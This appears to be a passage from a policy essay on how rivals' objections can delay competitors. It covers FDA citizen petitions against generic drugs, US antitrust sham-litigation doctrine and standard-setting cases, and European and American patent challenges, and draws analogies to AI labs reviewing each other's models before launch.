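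Even if all 23 generics did wait, that is a small number over five years beside the 722 approvals in fiscal 2022 alone. But the cost depends on which drugs they are. Carrier and Wander estimate that a petition delayed generic versions of Ambien, an insomnia drug, by 1,225 days and cost consumers $3.1 billion, or about $2.5 million a day. With stakes like that, a company can lose almost every petition it files and still come out ahead. (That delay came before section 505(q), and nothing in the recent reports suggests that one so long could happen again.)

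### What a denial says about motive

The FDA could deny most of a company's petitions even if the company believed in all of them. The FDA's own scientists examine every generic, so a petitioner is mostly looking for faults that they would otherwise miss. Those faults should be rare, and even a careful company will usually be wrong when it claims to have found one. A granted petition doesn't always mean the company found a fault, since it may have asked for something the FDA was going to do anyway. A 92% denial rate shows that these petitions are a poor guide to which generics have a problem, but not how many petitioners knew their objections were wrong.

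Comparing different kinds of petition gives better evidence of motive. Brand makers succeeded 37% of the time against other brands and 20% of the time against generics, and petitions filed near a patent's expiry succeeded about one-sixth as often as the rest. Both gaps are what we would expect if companies lower their standards when a delay is worth more to them. But petitions against other brands might concern easier questions, and a company may honestly learn about a generic only shortly before the patent expires. Still, it's hard to see why honest petitioners would make so much weaker scientific arguments in the last six months of a patent. Petitioners must certify when they learned the facts, and those dates could help settle this by showing how many late filers had known them for a year.

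The FDA rarely says that a petitioner meant to cause delay. In fiscal 2021, it did not conclude that delay was the primary purpose of any petition. This is only weak evidence that petitioners act in good faith, because motive is hard to establish and the agency gains little by trying when it can deny a petition on scientific grounds.

### ViroPharma's 46 filings

Vancocin is a capsule of the antibiotic vancomycin, which doctors use against a gut infection that can be fatal. ViroPharma bought the drug from Eli Lilly in 2004. In 2006 the FDA recommended an easier test for generic versions. A maker could show in test tubes that its capsule dissolved like the original, and would not have to run a slower, more expensive study in patients. ViroPharma began petitioning that year, as Reuters' *FTC sues Shire ViroPharma for fighting generic entry of Vancocin* (2017) reports.

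The FTC counts 43 filings by ViroPharma with the FDA and three lawsuits against the agency between 2006 and 2012. The FTC's complaint, quoted in Brennan's *FTC* (2017), calls that by far the most any firm has ever filed about a single drug. According to Consumerist's *Feds* (2017), ViroPharma's eleventh petition suddenly claimed that Vancocin contained a secret inactive ingredient that might affect how well the drug worked, but gave no evidence. A panel of 16 advisers rejected ViroPharma's position, but the company kept filing.

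On April 9, 2012, the FDA largely denied the petition that ViroPharma had submitted on March 17, 2006. Karst (2012), in *FDA Denies ViroPharma Citizen Petition and Approves Generic VANCOCIN*, reported that the agency issued an 87-page response and approved three generics at the same time. Karst's law firm represented one of the three makers. The agency also refused ViroPharma three more years of exclusive sales, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Vancocin Generics Launch As FDA Finds ViroPharma’s Label Fails “Significant New Use” Test* (2012).

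ViroPharma filed its first petition 18 months before Congress passed section 505(q), and it kept filing for years afterwards. A deadline for each petition doesn't stop a company from filing another. Supplements cause a similar problem, because FDA staff have to read each new argument before the agency can give an answer that courts will uphold.

The petitions probably didn't cause the whole six-year wait. While they were pending, the FDA was also changing its position on how to test these generics. An item listed with Pink Sheet's *FDA Revisits Wellbutrin Generics* (2008) says that the agency had tightened its standards for generic oral vancomycin in draft guidance, though not by enough to keep generics out. The FDA would therefore have had to spend some time on a real scientific question about the test in any case, though that doesn't show it needed 43 filings to do so.

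The FTC sued in February 2017, nearly five years after the generics went on sale. By then the drug company Shire had bought ViroPharma for $4.2 billion. The FTC alleged that consumers and other buyers had paid hundreds of millions of dollars extra, according to BioPharma Dive. Shire denied that the petitions lacked support. The courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years before.

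### A generic that did have a fault

Wellbutrin XL is an antidepressant tablet that releases its active ingredient, bupropion, slowly enough for patients to take it once a day. Its Canadian maker, Biovail, petitioned the FDA on December 20, 2005 for stricter tests of generic versions. Biovail (2005) said it wanted to protect patients against serious risks, particularly seizures. Karst (2012), in *Pennsylvania District Court Issues an XL Decision in WELLBUTRIN XL Antitrust*, lists what the company wanted generic makers to do:

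- measure the drug's three active metabolites (the substances that the body turns it into) as well as bupropion itself
- show that their tablets were equivalent to two older forms of Wellbutrin, not just to Wellbutrin XL
- test at steady state, after people have taken the drug long enough for its level in the blood to settle
- check that alcohol doesn't make the tablet release its whole dose at once

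Impax, which had a generic waiting for approval, replied through a lawyer two months later. Czaban (2006), in *Comments of Impax Laboratories, Inc. In Opposition to Biovail's Citizen Petition*, called the petition a sham and a last-minute attempt to extend a monopoly. He also made some good scientific points. Biovail had cited a study of 32 people to suggest that metabolites might affect the risk of seizures, but the study tested whether food changes how the body absorbs the drug and didn't look at seizures.

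In August 2006 Biovail sued the FDA. FDAnews' *Biovail Seeks to Restrict Approvals of Generic Wellbutrin XL* reports that the company wanted a court to make the agency resolve the petition at least a week before approving any generic, to give itself time to sue again. Pharmacy Times' *BIOVAIL SUES FDA OVER GENERIC WELLBUTRIN XL* (2006) says Biovail argued that a sudden approval would do "irreparable" harm to the company. American courts ask for irreparable harm before they grant an emergency order, so this argument is less damning than it sounds.

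The FDA answered Biovail's petition on December 14, 2006, 359 days after it was filed. Under today's 150-day limit, a final answer would have been due by May 19. The agency's docket, FDA's *Criteria of Generic Version of Wellbutrin XL* (2007), lists only an acknowledgment on the day of filing and a letter in June as earlier replies to Biovail's lawyers. The FDA agreed that generic makers should measure the main metabolite and submit the alcohol data, but it refused Biovail's other requests. Impax had said in February that it had already done both.

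Carrier and Wander say the petition delayed the generics by 133 days and cost consumers $600 million. In 2012, a federal court hearing a case against Biovail was not convinced that the requests the FDA refused had done any damage. Karst explains that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that these requests delayed the generics any longer than the ones the FDA granted.

The FDA approved Impax's generic that same December, and Teva sold it as Budeprion XL in 150 mg and 300 mg tablets. Impax had tested only the 150 mg tablet in people, and the FDA assumed that the 300 mg tablet would behave the same way. The FDA itself had recommended studying only the 150 mg strength, and later explained that higher doses carried a potential risk of seizures.

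Patients soon reported that the 300 mg generic didn't work as well as the brand. The FDA received 85 reports in the first half of 2007, most about loss of effect after a switch. It reviewed the generic and reaffirmed its equivalence to the brand in April 2008, according to Citeline's *Teva’s generic Wellbutrin XL equivalence validated*. The concerns continued, and by September the agency was considering tests at 300 mg.

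FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) describes what happened next. The agency asked Impax and Teva to test the 300 mg tablet, including in patients who had complained. The companies abandoned the study in late 2011 because they couldn't recruit enough of these patients. By then the FDA had arranged its own study in 24 healthy volunteers, which produced results in August 2012. The generic released bupropion into the blood at a different rate and to a different extent from Wellbutrin XL. In October the FDA announced that the two were not equivalent, and Impax asked it to withdraw the generic's approval.

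The FDA had approved 300 mg generics from four other companies based on tests at 150 mg. According to RAPS, it approved at least one as late as July 2010, when it already knew of the concerns. The agency now told all four companies to test the 300 mg tablet. Three of the generics passed, but Watson's failed, and the company agreed to withdraw it in 2013. In total, two of the five generics were not equivalent at that dose. The head of the FDA's generics office said the episode had led the agency to change its policy, according to RAPS.

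Biovail's petition had not raised this fault. None of its four requests was for a test of the 300 mg tablet. The company said it was worried about seizures, whereas the faulty generic might not work well enough. Biovail still didn't identify the fault when Teva later proposed its study. It said bioequivalence wasn't the issue and called for a much larger trial with a different design, according to Pink Sheet's *Wellbutrin XL Generic Needs Longer Study To Assess Switch Issues, Biovail Asserts*.

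Biovail still deserves some credit for telling the FDA that the tests for these generics were too lenient. The FDA eventually agreed, though for a different reason. Granting the requests it refused might even have exposed the fault by accident. In Biovail's own studies against the older forms of Wellbutrin, which Czaban quotes from the drug's label, people took the 300 mg tablet every day for two weeks. If the FDA had made generic makers copy those studies, Impax would have had to test the tablet that later failed.

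Impax dismissed Biovail's petition as baseless, but the FDA later found that Impax's own 300 mg tablet was not equivalent. Impax may well have believed what it wrote, since it had followed the agency's rules and passed the tests it was given. Trying to work out in 2006 which company was more honest would have revealed very little about the tablet. The fault was found only after patients complained and the FDA ran a small study.

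The generics also weren't yet on sale in 2005, so Biovail could criticize the test methods but couldn't easily test the drugs itself. A reviewing lab with access to a competitor's model could run its own tests, which is a reason to expect more from cross-lab review than from drug petitions.

### Guidance and bills since 2019

In September 2019 the FDA issued final guidance on how it recognizes petitions meant to cause delay. According to the Center for Biosimilars, the signs include scientific claims with little or no supporting data, a subject on which the agency has already invited public comment, and the petitioner's history with the agency. The FDA says it will refer such petitions to the FTC and report them to Congress.

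Petitions have become rarer. The FDA told Congress that the number had been falling for several years by fiscal 2021, and the seven in fiscal 2022 were well below the 16 a year that brand makers were filing against generics after the 2007 law. The agency thinks the 2019 guidance's interpretation of the statute may be part of the reason. Companies may now expect less from a petition. Fewer petitions may also fall under section 505(q) as now interpreted, in which case some of the decline is only a change in what the agency counts.

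Members of Congress have tried several times to add a financial penalty, most recently with the Stop STALLING Act, which senators introduced in March 2025. According to PolicySoup's *Stop STALLING Act*, the bill would let the FTC sue over objectively baseless petitions against generics and biosimilars and seek fines based on either revenue or the number of days. The law would presume that a petition was part of a series of shams if the health department had referred it as an attempt at delay. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in early April 2025. It went onto the Senate's calendar on April 10, and CongressDocket's *Stop STALLING Act* lists no later action.

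An earlier House version shows how hard it is to set an effective fine. According to Mandate's *HR-2374-116*, that version would have allowed a fine of up to $50,000 for each day the FDA spent reviewing a baseless petition. The FDA took 359 days to answer Biovail, so the fine could have reached about $18 million, or 3% of what Carrier and Wander think the delay cost consumers. But Biovail might well have paid nothing, because the FDA granted part of its petition.

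## When the law calls an objection a sham

The bills in Congress would penalize petitions that are "objectively baseless," a phrase from American antitrust law. The main antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids companies to restrain trade by agreement or to monopolize a market unfairly, and a victim that wins in court collects three times its losses. But a company generally can't be sued under the act for getting officials to hold up a competitor's product, because the courts treat petitioning the government as a right, even when a company is trying to ruin its rival.

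### The right to petition against a rival

Lawyers call this protection the *Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, after Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965. In *Noerr*, railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws against heavy trucks, claiming that the trucks damaged the roads and that truckers didn't pay their share of the cost. The Court ruled for the railroads even though their main purpose was to hurt a competitor. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Court discussed *Noerr* again and repeated its earlier explanation that the Sherman Act "condemns trade restraints, not political activity".

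If a government restricts trade at a company's request, the restriction is still the government's act. Officials also need information about the products they regulate, and competitors often have it. Musk's case for rival review rests on a similar point about what competitors know.

A company that campaigns publicly for new legislation keeps its immunity even if the campaign is deceptive, but it can lose that immunity through deception in a court or before an agency that is deciding a case. A reviewing lab that exaggerated a hazard would therefore run more risk in a formal licensing proceeding than in an op-ed calling for a law.

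### The two-step test

The immunity doesn't cover a *sham*, in which a company only pretends to want something from the government and uses the process itself to hurt a competitor. Lower courts disagreed for years about how to recognize one. The U.S. Supreme Court set the test they now use in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993).

A resort in Palm Springs rented videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. Columbia and seven other film studios, which also licensed films to hotels through a cable service, sued for copyright infringement. The studios lost because a hotel room isn't a public place, so playing a film there isn't a public performance. The resort said the suit was a sham.

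The U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge must first decide whether a suit was so weak that "no reasonable litigant could realistically expect success on the merits". Only then may the judge look at motive, and consider whether the company that sued was trying to hurt its competitor through the process (its cost and delay, for instance) rather than the outcome. Columbia's suit easily passed the first step, since other federal courts had sided with copyright owners in similar cases about video rental. Proving both steps only removes the immunity, and the plaintiff must still prove an antitrust violation.

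The order of the steps keeps out most evidence of motive. The resort wanted to find out whether the studios could ever have won enough money to justify the cost of suing, which would have been good evidence of their motive. The Court said the resort had no right to that evidence unless the suit was baseless. By the same reasoning, an email showing that a studio executive hoped to bankrupt the resort would have made no difference.

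The Court also put no number on "realistically". Elsewhere in the opinion it referred to "some likelihood of success", which sounds like a low bar. The FDA granted about 8% of the drug petitions filed between 2011 and 2015, and a brand-name company could plausibly argue that a chance of success at that rate is enough.

### True, trivial and late

The lab in the earlier example finds a working jailbreak on day 2 of its review and reports it on day 13, the day before launch. If it reports the jailbreak to a government department and the developer later sues, the judge would first decide whether a reasonable lab could have expected the department to act on a jailbreak that produces working attack code. It clearly could, so the objection would not count as a sham, even though it was strategic. The suit would fail at that step, and the court would not examine the eleven-day delay.

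Trivial objections are a bit harder to classify. If a lab asked the department to block a launch because the model can explain a common type of malware, the request might well be baseless. But if the lab asked only for an extra warning in the developer's safety report, it could reasonably expect to get one, and the department might take just as long to answer. In 1993, Justice Stevens agreed that Columbia should win, but wrote that a suit could still be a sham if the only success anyone could expect was insignificant. Only Justice O'Connor joined him.

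The other seven justices had good reason to keep motive out of the first step. Stevens himself observed that every litigant presumably intends to harm its adversary. A test based on motive would catch almost every competitor that complained, including those that were right, and a developer could use it to demand years of a critic's internal documents. The Court's test protects honest objectors well, but it does very little about timing or exaggeration, which are the easiest ways to make a true objection more damaging.

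### When one filing follows another

A company that files repeatedly may get less protection. In *California Motor Transport* (1972), truckers accused a group of competitors of opposing their applications for operating rights one after another, regardless of the merits. The Court said that "a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims" could show abuse of the process. Some appeals courts now apply a separate test to a series of filings. They look at the series as a whole and decide whether the company filed as a matter of policy, without caring whether it had a case. Under this test, a few successes don't necessarily save the company, and courts consider motive much earlier in their analysis.

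Other judges are reluctant to go so far. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, considered 24 filings that the cable company OneLink had made against a competitor, PRTC. It assumed that none of the filings had won anything meaningful but that each had been objectively reasonable, and it ruled for OneLink.

Those two assumptions are harder to reconcile than they seem. If each filing had an independent 20% chance of success, OneLink would have lost all 24 less than 1% of the time. With a 5% chance, it would have lost them all about 29% of the time. So a long losing streak suggests that the claims were weak, though not necessarily hopeless, and a judge who considers each filing separately will miss that. For a reviewing lab, a series could mean objections to successive launches, which would take years to accumulate, or repeated supplements about a single model, which might take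 a month.

### The tests applied to drug petitions

Arava is a rheumatoid arthritis drug made by Aventis. Patients start with a *loading dose* of 100 mg a day for three days and then take 10 or 20 mg tablets. Generic companies applied to copy it on March 10, 2004, the day Aventis's exclusive rights ended. Aventis learned that generic companies in Canada were selling only the two smaller tablets and guessed that American ones would do the same. On March 31, 2005, more than a year after the applications, it petitioned the FDA not to approve any generic unless the company either made a 100 mg tablet or showed that five 20 mg tablets were equivalent to one 100 mg tablet. Troutman's *Antitrust Sham Pharmaceutical Citizen Petition Not Protected by Noerr-Pennington Doctrine* explains that a drug wholesaler, Louisiana Wholesale, later alleged that the petition arrived just before final approval of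 five generics.

The FDA denied the petition 166 days later and approved six generics the same day. It said Aventis had ignored an obvious third possibility, that a generic's label could simply tell patients to start with Aventis's own 100 mg tablet. The wholesaler sued in 2007 and lost before a jury the following year, as McKenzie (2008), in *Sanofi Victorious In Arava Antitrust Class Action*, reported. (Sanofi-Aventis was the parent company by then.)

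The jurors decided that the petition wasn't objectively baseless, so they never reached the question of motive. Judge Harold Baer of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York upheld their decision in *Louisiana Wholesale Drug Co., Inc. v. Sanofi-Aventis*, and his account of the evidence makes the verdict look reasonable. An expert who had worked at the FDA found no earlier petition about a loading dose. The generic makers had disagreed among themselves about what to put on their labels. One of them, Barr, had proposed packs of five 20 mg tablets, and the FDA told it to drop the idea or run the kind of study Aventis was asking for.

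Aventis may still have wanted the delay more than an answer to its petition. The employee who thought of the petition worked in its "Life Cycle Management" group, and Aventis had itself stopped selling the 100 mg tablet in pharmacies. The company had noticed a real gap in the rules, which was enough to win. But a generic maker could have filled that gap by adding a sentence to its label. The two-step test also gave Aventis no reason to raise the issue a year earlier.

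ViroPharma's 43 filings about Vancocin looked like a better case for the sham exception. According to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint, a consultant advised the company in November 2005 to petition "sooner than later", but warned that it couldn't convince the FDA without clinical data. The company filed without the data, which strongly suggests that it didn't expect to win, although it could have hoped to find data later.

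No court decided whether those filings were a sham. The trial judge thought the FTC had alleged enough to get past the immunity at that early stage, but he dismissed the case because it didn't meet the requirements of section 13(b) of the FTC's governing statute. The Third Circuit agreed in *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma, Inc.* (2019). Section 13(b) lets the FTC go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. When the FTC sued, ViroPharma's last filing was almost five years old, and its new owner, Shire, had sold Vancocin. The FTC argued that a past violation and a reasonable likelihood of another should be enough, but the Third Circuit held that the statute's wording didn't allow this.

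The FTC could have brought the case before its own administrative judges, who can act on past conduct. But that would have led to an order to stop, with fines of up to $10,000 for each later violation of the order, and ViroPharma had already stopped. The ruling was about the FTC's powers, so it doesn't protect a company from lawsuits by its victims. The case does show how a company can benefit from delay twice, first while officials work through its objections and again while enforcers decide whether to act.

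### A letter about boilers

These cases all involve requests to a government. If AI developers reviewed each other by agreement, private companies would be judging a competitor's product, so the closest parallels are industry bodies that write safety codes or test equipment. Competitors have abused these bodies too. The best-documented example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

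A boiler that runs dry can explode, so it needs a cutoff that stops the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for cutoffs for decades with a float that sank with the water. Hydrolevel entered the market in the mid-1960s with a fixed probe. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so Hydrolevel added a short time delay to keep a momentary dip from shutting the boiler off. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, a McDonnell & Miller customer for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

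The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the boiler safety code, which 46 states had adopted. Industry volunteers did much of the work on it. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the section on heating boilers. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at a boiler insurance company. ITT, the conglomerate that controlled the insurer, bought McDonnell & Miller within the year.

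James, Hardin and others from McDonnell & Miller met and decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy the code. James and Hardin helped to write the letter, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another vice president of the company signed it. ASME's staff routinely forwarded such letters to the chairman of the subcommittee, who was Hardin, and he wrote the reply. He treated it as "unofficial", so he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. A full-time ASME employee then signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's letterhead.

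The reply, dated April 29, 1971, said that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water wouldn't fall to a dangerous level before the fuel stopped. That would be true of a cutoff mounted at the lowest safe level, but an appeals court later pointed out that if the cutoff is mounted a little higher, the fuel stops in time even with the delay. McDonnell & Miller instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

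Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later, from a former customer, and in March 1972 it demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee, which voted to confirm the first part of the letter. In June, ASME's main boiler committee wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays. But the committee also confirmed the "intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary.

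After the Wall Street Journal wrote about Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had behaved properly. It never discovered that James had been involved in the original question. His involvement came out in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee, almost four years after the letter. Hydrolevel sued within a few months. Before the trial, it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

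McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME went to trial, and the trial court ordered it to pay about $7.5 million, but an appeals court sent the award back as too high. The Supreme Court then ruled against ASME, 6 to 3. Five justices held ASME responsible for what its volunteers did in its name, whether or not it had approved the scheme or gained from it. They reasoned that only ASME could supervise the volunteers, and that if it were liable only for acts it had approved, it would be best off not checking on them. Chief Justice Burger, the sixth, thought it enough that the jury had found that ASME ratified or adopted what the volunteers did. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

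The letter may have reflected company strategy rather than a lapse by two individuals. In November 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James because of his skill at getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and said it had helped the company reach a market share of more than 70%.

One "unofficial" letter did so much damage because it came from ASME. A McDonnell & Miller brochure making the same argument would have convinced far fewer people. Similarly, an objection to an OpenAI model would look more credible coming from a joint safety panel than from xAI, a competitor. The companies behind the scheme also paid only about a tenth as much as the original judgment against ASME, which is a weak deterrent to similar schemes.

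### Seals of approval and packed meetings

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a company that made gas heaters sued the American Gas Association, which tested burners and put a seal on those that passed. The company said that it had submitted its burner twice without getting approval, that competitors influenced the tests, and that two gas distributors refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it, ruling only that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, would break the law. On the company's account, the refusal to supply gas made the scheme so effective because customers could not use the heaters without gas, whereas a bad test result alone would have hurt sales.

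*Allied Tube* was about the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Nearly all of it was steel until 1980, when a competitor began offering a plastic version. The plastic was cheaper to install, but there was some scientific reason to fear it would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law, was due to vote on the plastic at its annual meeting.

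The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied, the largest producer, signed up 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390 and would have won easily without the recruits. The association's board refused to overturn the result because the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them.

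A jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the plastic was unsafe, but still held it liable because packing the meeting had subverted the association's process and was not the least restrictive way for the company to express its opposition. The damages were $3.8 million before tripling. Allied argued that it was immune because so many governments copied the code that influencing the association meant influencing them. The Court disagreed, 7 to 2, because the association was a private body and Allied had taken part in its decision as well as trying to persuade it.

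A company can thus lose even if it is sincere and has some science on its side. Under the two-step test for petitions to government, by contrast, a company acting in bad faith can win if its claim is good enough. The association approved the plastic in stages, for buildings of less than three stories in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987, which might mean the fumes had deserved caution in tall buildings. An honest debate in 1980 could have produced the same compromise three years earlier.

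More recent cases have narrowed the exposure. In 2023 a federal appeals court considered a suit by Geomatrix, a maker of septic systems, against two competitors and NSF International, which sets standards for such systems. Geomatrix said its competitors had spread falsehoods about its design and pushed for standards that would exclude it. According to A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Applies Noerr-Pennington To Private Standard-Setting Organization* (2023), the court found the defendants immune because state regulators had made the decisions that kept Geomatrix out of the market. In *Allied Tube*, too, the damages covered only the harm the code caused on its own, not the harm from governments adopting it.

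### Which of the four powers are protected

A lab that refers its objection to an authority has the best protection from antitrust law. It loses immunity only if the objection is a sham or, in a formal proceeding, if the lab misrepresents the facts. On the earlier assumptions, a referral was also the second most profitable of the four powers, netting $4.2 million for a lab that cared only about money. Antitrust law would do little to reduce that gain. The immunity would cover almost all of Musk's July plan, in which labs alert a government if a developer ignores them.

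Private advice to the developer isn't a petition to government, so the doctrine doesn't cover it. The advice hardly needs that protection, because the developer can ignore it and would struggle to show that it had lost anything. That would change if several labs together told a developer that they would stop doing business with it until it delayed a launch, which would look more like the gas companies' conduct in *Radiant Burners*.

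The law may or may not protect a lab that publishes test results, depending on how the lab uses them. A lab that publishes them to argue for a new law is in the position of the railroads. A lab whose sales team sends them to a competitor's customers is closer to McDonnell & Miller, and the Court noted in *Noerr* that nobody had found the railroads trying directly to persuade customers to avoid the truckers. Such a lab could also face false advertising claims, though these are hard to win. *Proximate cause defeats false advertising claims against standard setting body allegedly packed* (2023) describes how Geomatrix lost its own because it couldn't show a direct enough link between the statements and its losses.

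The riskiest power is a hold under a private agreement that lets each lab stop another's launch, because a competitor would be making the decision. Allied lost its immunity for that reason. Its lawyer conceded that the company would not have been immune if the association had given steel makers a veto over the code. A hold that a government imposes after a lab complains is probably different, because the lab has only asked for it.

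A defendant that loses immunity can still win the case. Most courts weigh the harm that a private safety standard does to competition against its benefits. The Supreme Court said in *Allied Tube* that such standards can have real advantages if they rest on objective expert judgment and the body's procedures keep out members' commercial bias. Plaintiffs often lose even when immunity isn't at issue. In 2022, a maker of football helmet equipment lost a suit against a safety standards body and several helmet companies, according to A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Antitrust Lawsuit Against Football Helmet Manufacturers* (2022). A private review in which a neutral party decided whether to hold back a model would be much easier to defend than one in which rivals voted.

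### Would the threat of a suit silence honest labs?

Justice Powell thought the ruling against ASME would have that effect. He pointed out in his dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the society to a judgment that could destroy many nonprofit organizations. He saw no way for a body of volunteers to protect itself fully, and suggested that ASME might stop answering questions. The public would then lose an inexpensive source of safety information.

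An AI developer reviewing a rival's model could have a similar worry. Suppose a three-week hold costs the rival $39 million a week, as assumed earlier. The rival loses $117 million, which a court would triple to $351 million. If an honest reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a jury will wrongly find against it, its expected cost of objecting is $3.5 million, plus legal fees.

The threat of that cost is meant to discourage self-interested objections, but it could discourage disinterested ones first. A direct competitor that expects $15.6 million from the same hold might accept the risk and object anyway. A small developer with no competing product, or a university team that helps with the tests, gains nothing from the delay and would have good reason to keep quiet.

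Powell's prediction about ASME was too gloomy. The society had already responded to Hydrolevel's suit by publishing every written technical question about its codes along with the answer. In a few cases, the accompanying review found technical errors, and ASME issued corrections. The majority took this as proof that liability encourages better procedures. It also left room for honest mistakes, noting that nobody in the case was challenging "a good-faith interpretation" with reasonable support in health or safety. But a cautious company lawyer would notice that the majority did not promise such interpretations would always be safe from suit.

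Fear of a lawsuit could keep a reviewing lab silent, but that danger seems limited to private holds and other joint decisions. The lab can still tell the developer or the government what it found, and in *Allied Tube* the Court said that companies remain free to argue "accurate scientific evidence" before a nonpartisan private body. The law can do much less about a lab that waits until day 13 and then goes to the government with a true report.

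## Rivals' challenges to patents

Companies challenge competitors' patents for money, and they are right far more often than the drug makers that petition against generics. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years from the application. Its numbered *claims* define what it covers. Patent examiners are supposed to reject claims to anything old or obvious, but they have limited time to search for earlier work and miss some of it. A rival that wants to sell something similar has good reason to search harder.

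### Opposition in Europe

Once the European Patent Office (EPO) has granted a patent, anyone has nine months to file an *opposition*. The opponent can argue, for instance, that the invention wasn't new, that it was obvious, or that the patent doesn't explain it well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. An opposition must include evidence and arguments. A company can in effect file anonymously, through its attorney or a shell company, according to the patent attorneys Mewburn Ellis. The official fee is under €1,000, and each side normally pays its own lawyers.

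Three experienced examiners decide the case, and the chair is never the person who chaired the panel that granted the patent. They can uphold, narrow or revoke the patent, and their decision applies in every country where the patent is in force. The parties appeal about 42% of these decisions to separate boards, whose members include technical judges.

A patent stays in force while it is being challenged, and even if the examiners revoke it, an appeal suspends the revocation. A standard case took 19.1 months on average in 2025, and the delay helps the owner. The challenger therefore wants a quick decision, whereas a brand-name drug maker with a petition pending at the FDA is happy to wait.

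In 2024, according to EPO figures, 27% of oppositions ended with the patent revoked, 44% with it narrowed and 23% with it upheld as granted. The other 6% closed without any of these decisions. The shares have changed little since 2015, and the EPO describes the 2025 outcomes as consistent with earlier years.

Narrowed patents are hard to count as wins or losses, because the owner might have given up a claim that nobody cared about or lost the one claim that covered the rival's product. Challengers clearly won 27% of the time and got at least a narrower patent 71% of the time. Appeals push these figures up slightly. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *Annual Report of the Boards of Appeal 2025* (2026) shows that the boards revoked 378 patents that had survived opposition, about 19% of the appeals they settled, and restored a revoked patent in only about 1.5%.

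### Which patents rivals attack

Rivals oppose only 2.1% of granted patents. Harhoff and Reitzig (2004), in *Determinants of Opposition against EPO Patent Grants*, studied biotechnology and drug patents that the European Patent Office granted between 1978 and 1996, and found that 8.6% of them drew an opposition. Valuable patents were more likely to be opposed, with value judged partly by how often later patents cited them and how many countries their owners had sought protection in. They also found more oppositions in fields with many existing patents and in those with high technical or market uncertainty.

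Recent cases fit this pattern. Mewburn Ellis' *Most opposed patents of 2025* ranks patents for Entresto, a heart drug, and Jardiance, a diabetes drug, highest. Two tobacco competitors, Nicoventures and Philip Morris, are among the three busiest opponents in GreyB's *EPO Opposition*. The third is Strawman Limited, which presumably files for clients that want to stay anonymous.

Opponents choose patents that are worth attacking and that they think they can beat, so the success rate of oppositions isn't the error rate of patents in general. Wilson Gunn's *Patent oppositions at the European Patent Office* (2025) suggests that about a third of all granted patents would be invalid if the opposition results also held for unopposed patents, which they almost certainly don't.

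The office's own audits give a better idea of the overall error rate. Auditors check a random sample of patents just before grant, and in 2025 they found no problem affecting validity in 88.8% of them. If the other 11.2% are faulty, 10,000 patents would include 1,120 faulty ones. Rivals would oppose 210 patents and get 149 revoked or narrowed. If those 149 are all faulty and the other 61 are sound, rivals would oppose about 13% of the faulty patents and 0.7% of the sound ones, making a faulty patent about 19 times as likely to be opposed.

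That ratio is rough. An auditor has less time than a rival with a research department and will miss faults the rival would find, and an opposition panel may narrow a patent for a reason the auditors would have thought minor. But the ratio would have to be very far off for these rivals to be as indiscriminate as the drug petitioners.

On the same assumptions, rivals left 87% of the faulty patents alone. Many of those were probably worth too little to challenge. There is also a free-rider problem, since one company pays for the opposition and all its competitors benefit if the patent is revoked. Opposition rates also differ by field, from 8.5% of agricultural and food patents in 2025 to 0.5% of digital ones, and differences in quality are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If AI developers could choose which models to review, they might similarly review the ones that threatened their sales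 carefully and ignore a dangerous model from a small company.

### The American version

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has offered a similar procedure, *inter partes review*, since 2012. Its Patent Trial and Appeal Board, made up of judges with technical training, decides whether the challenged claims were new and not obvious. Anyone except the owner can file, starting nine months after the grant. A company that the owner has sued for infringement must file within a year of receiving the complaint.

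The American procedure is more demanding for challengers than the European one. A challenger must first show a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim, and the office can still refuse to hear the case. If the office accepts it, the board has a year to decide, or 18 months with good cause. The official fees for an ordinary petition are about $52,000, and the office refunds over half if it refuses the case. Lawyers and expert witnesses often cost several hundred thousand dollars more.

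The greatest risk for a challenger is probably losing arguments it could have used in court. After a final decision, it can't argue there that the same claims are invalid on any ground it raised or reasonably could have raised in the review. A company facing an infringement suit may therefore lose its best defense by filing a weak petition. In Europe, by contrast, an unsuccessful opponent can make the same case again in a national court.

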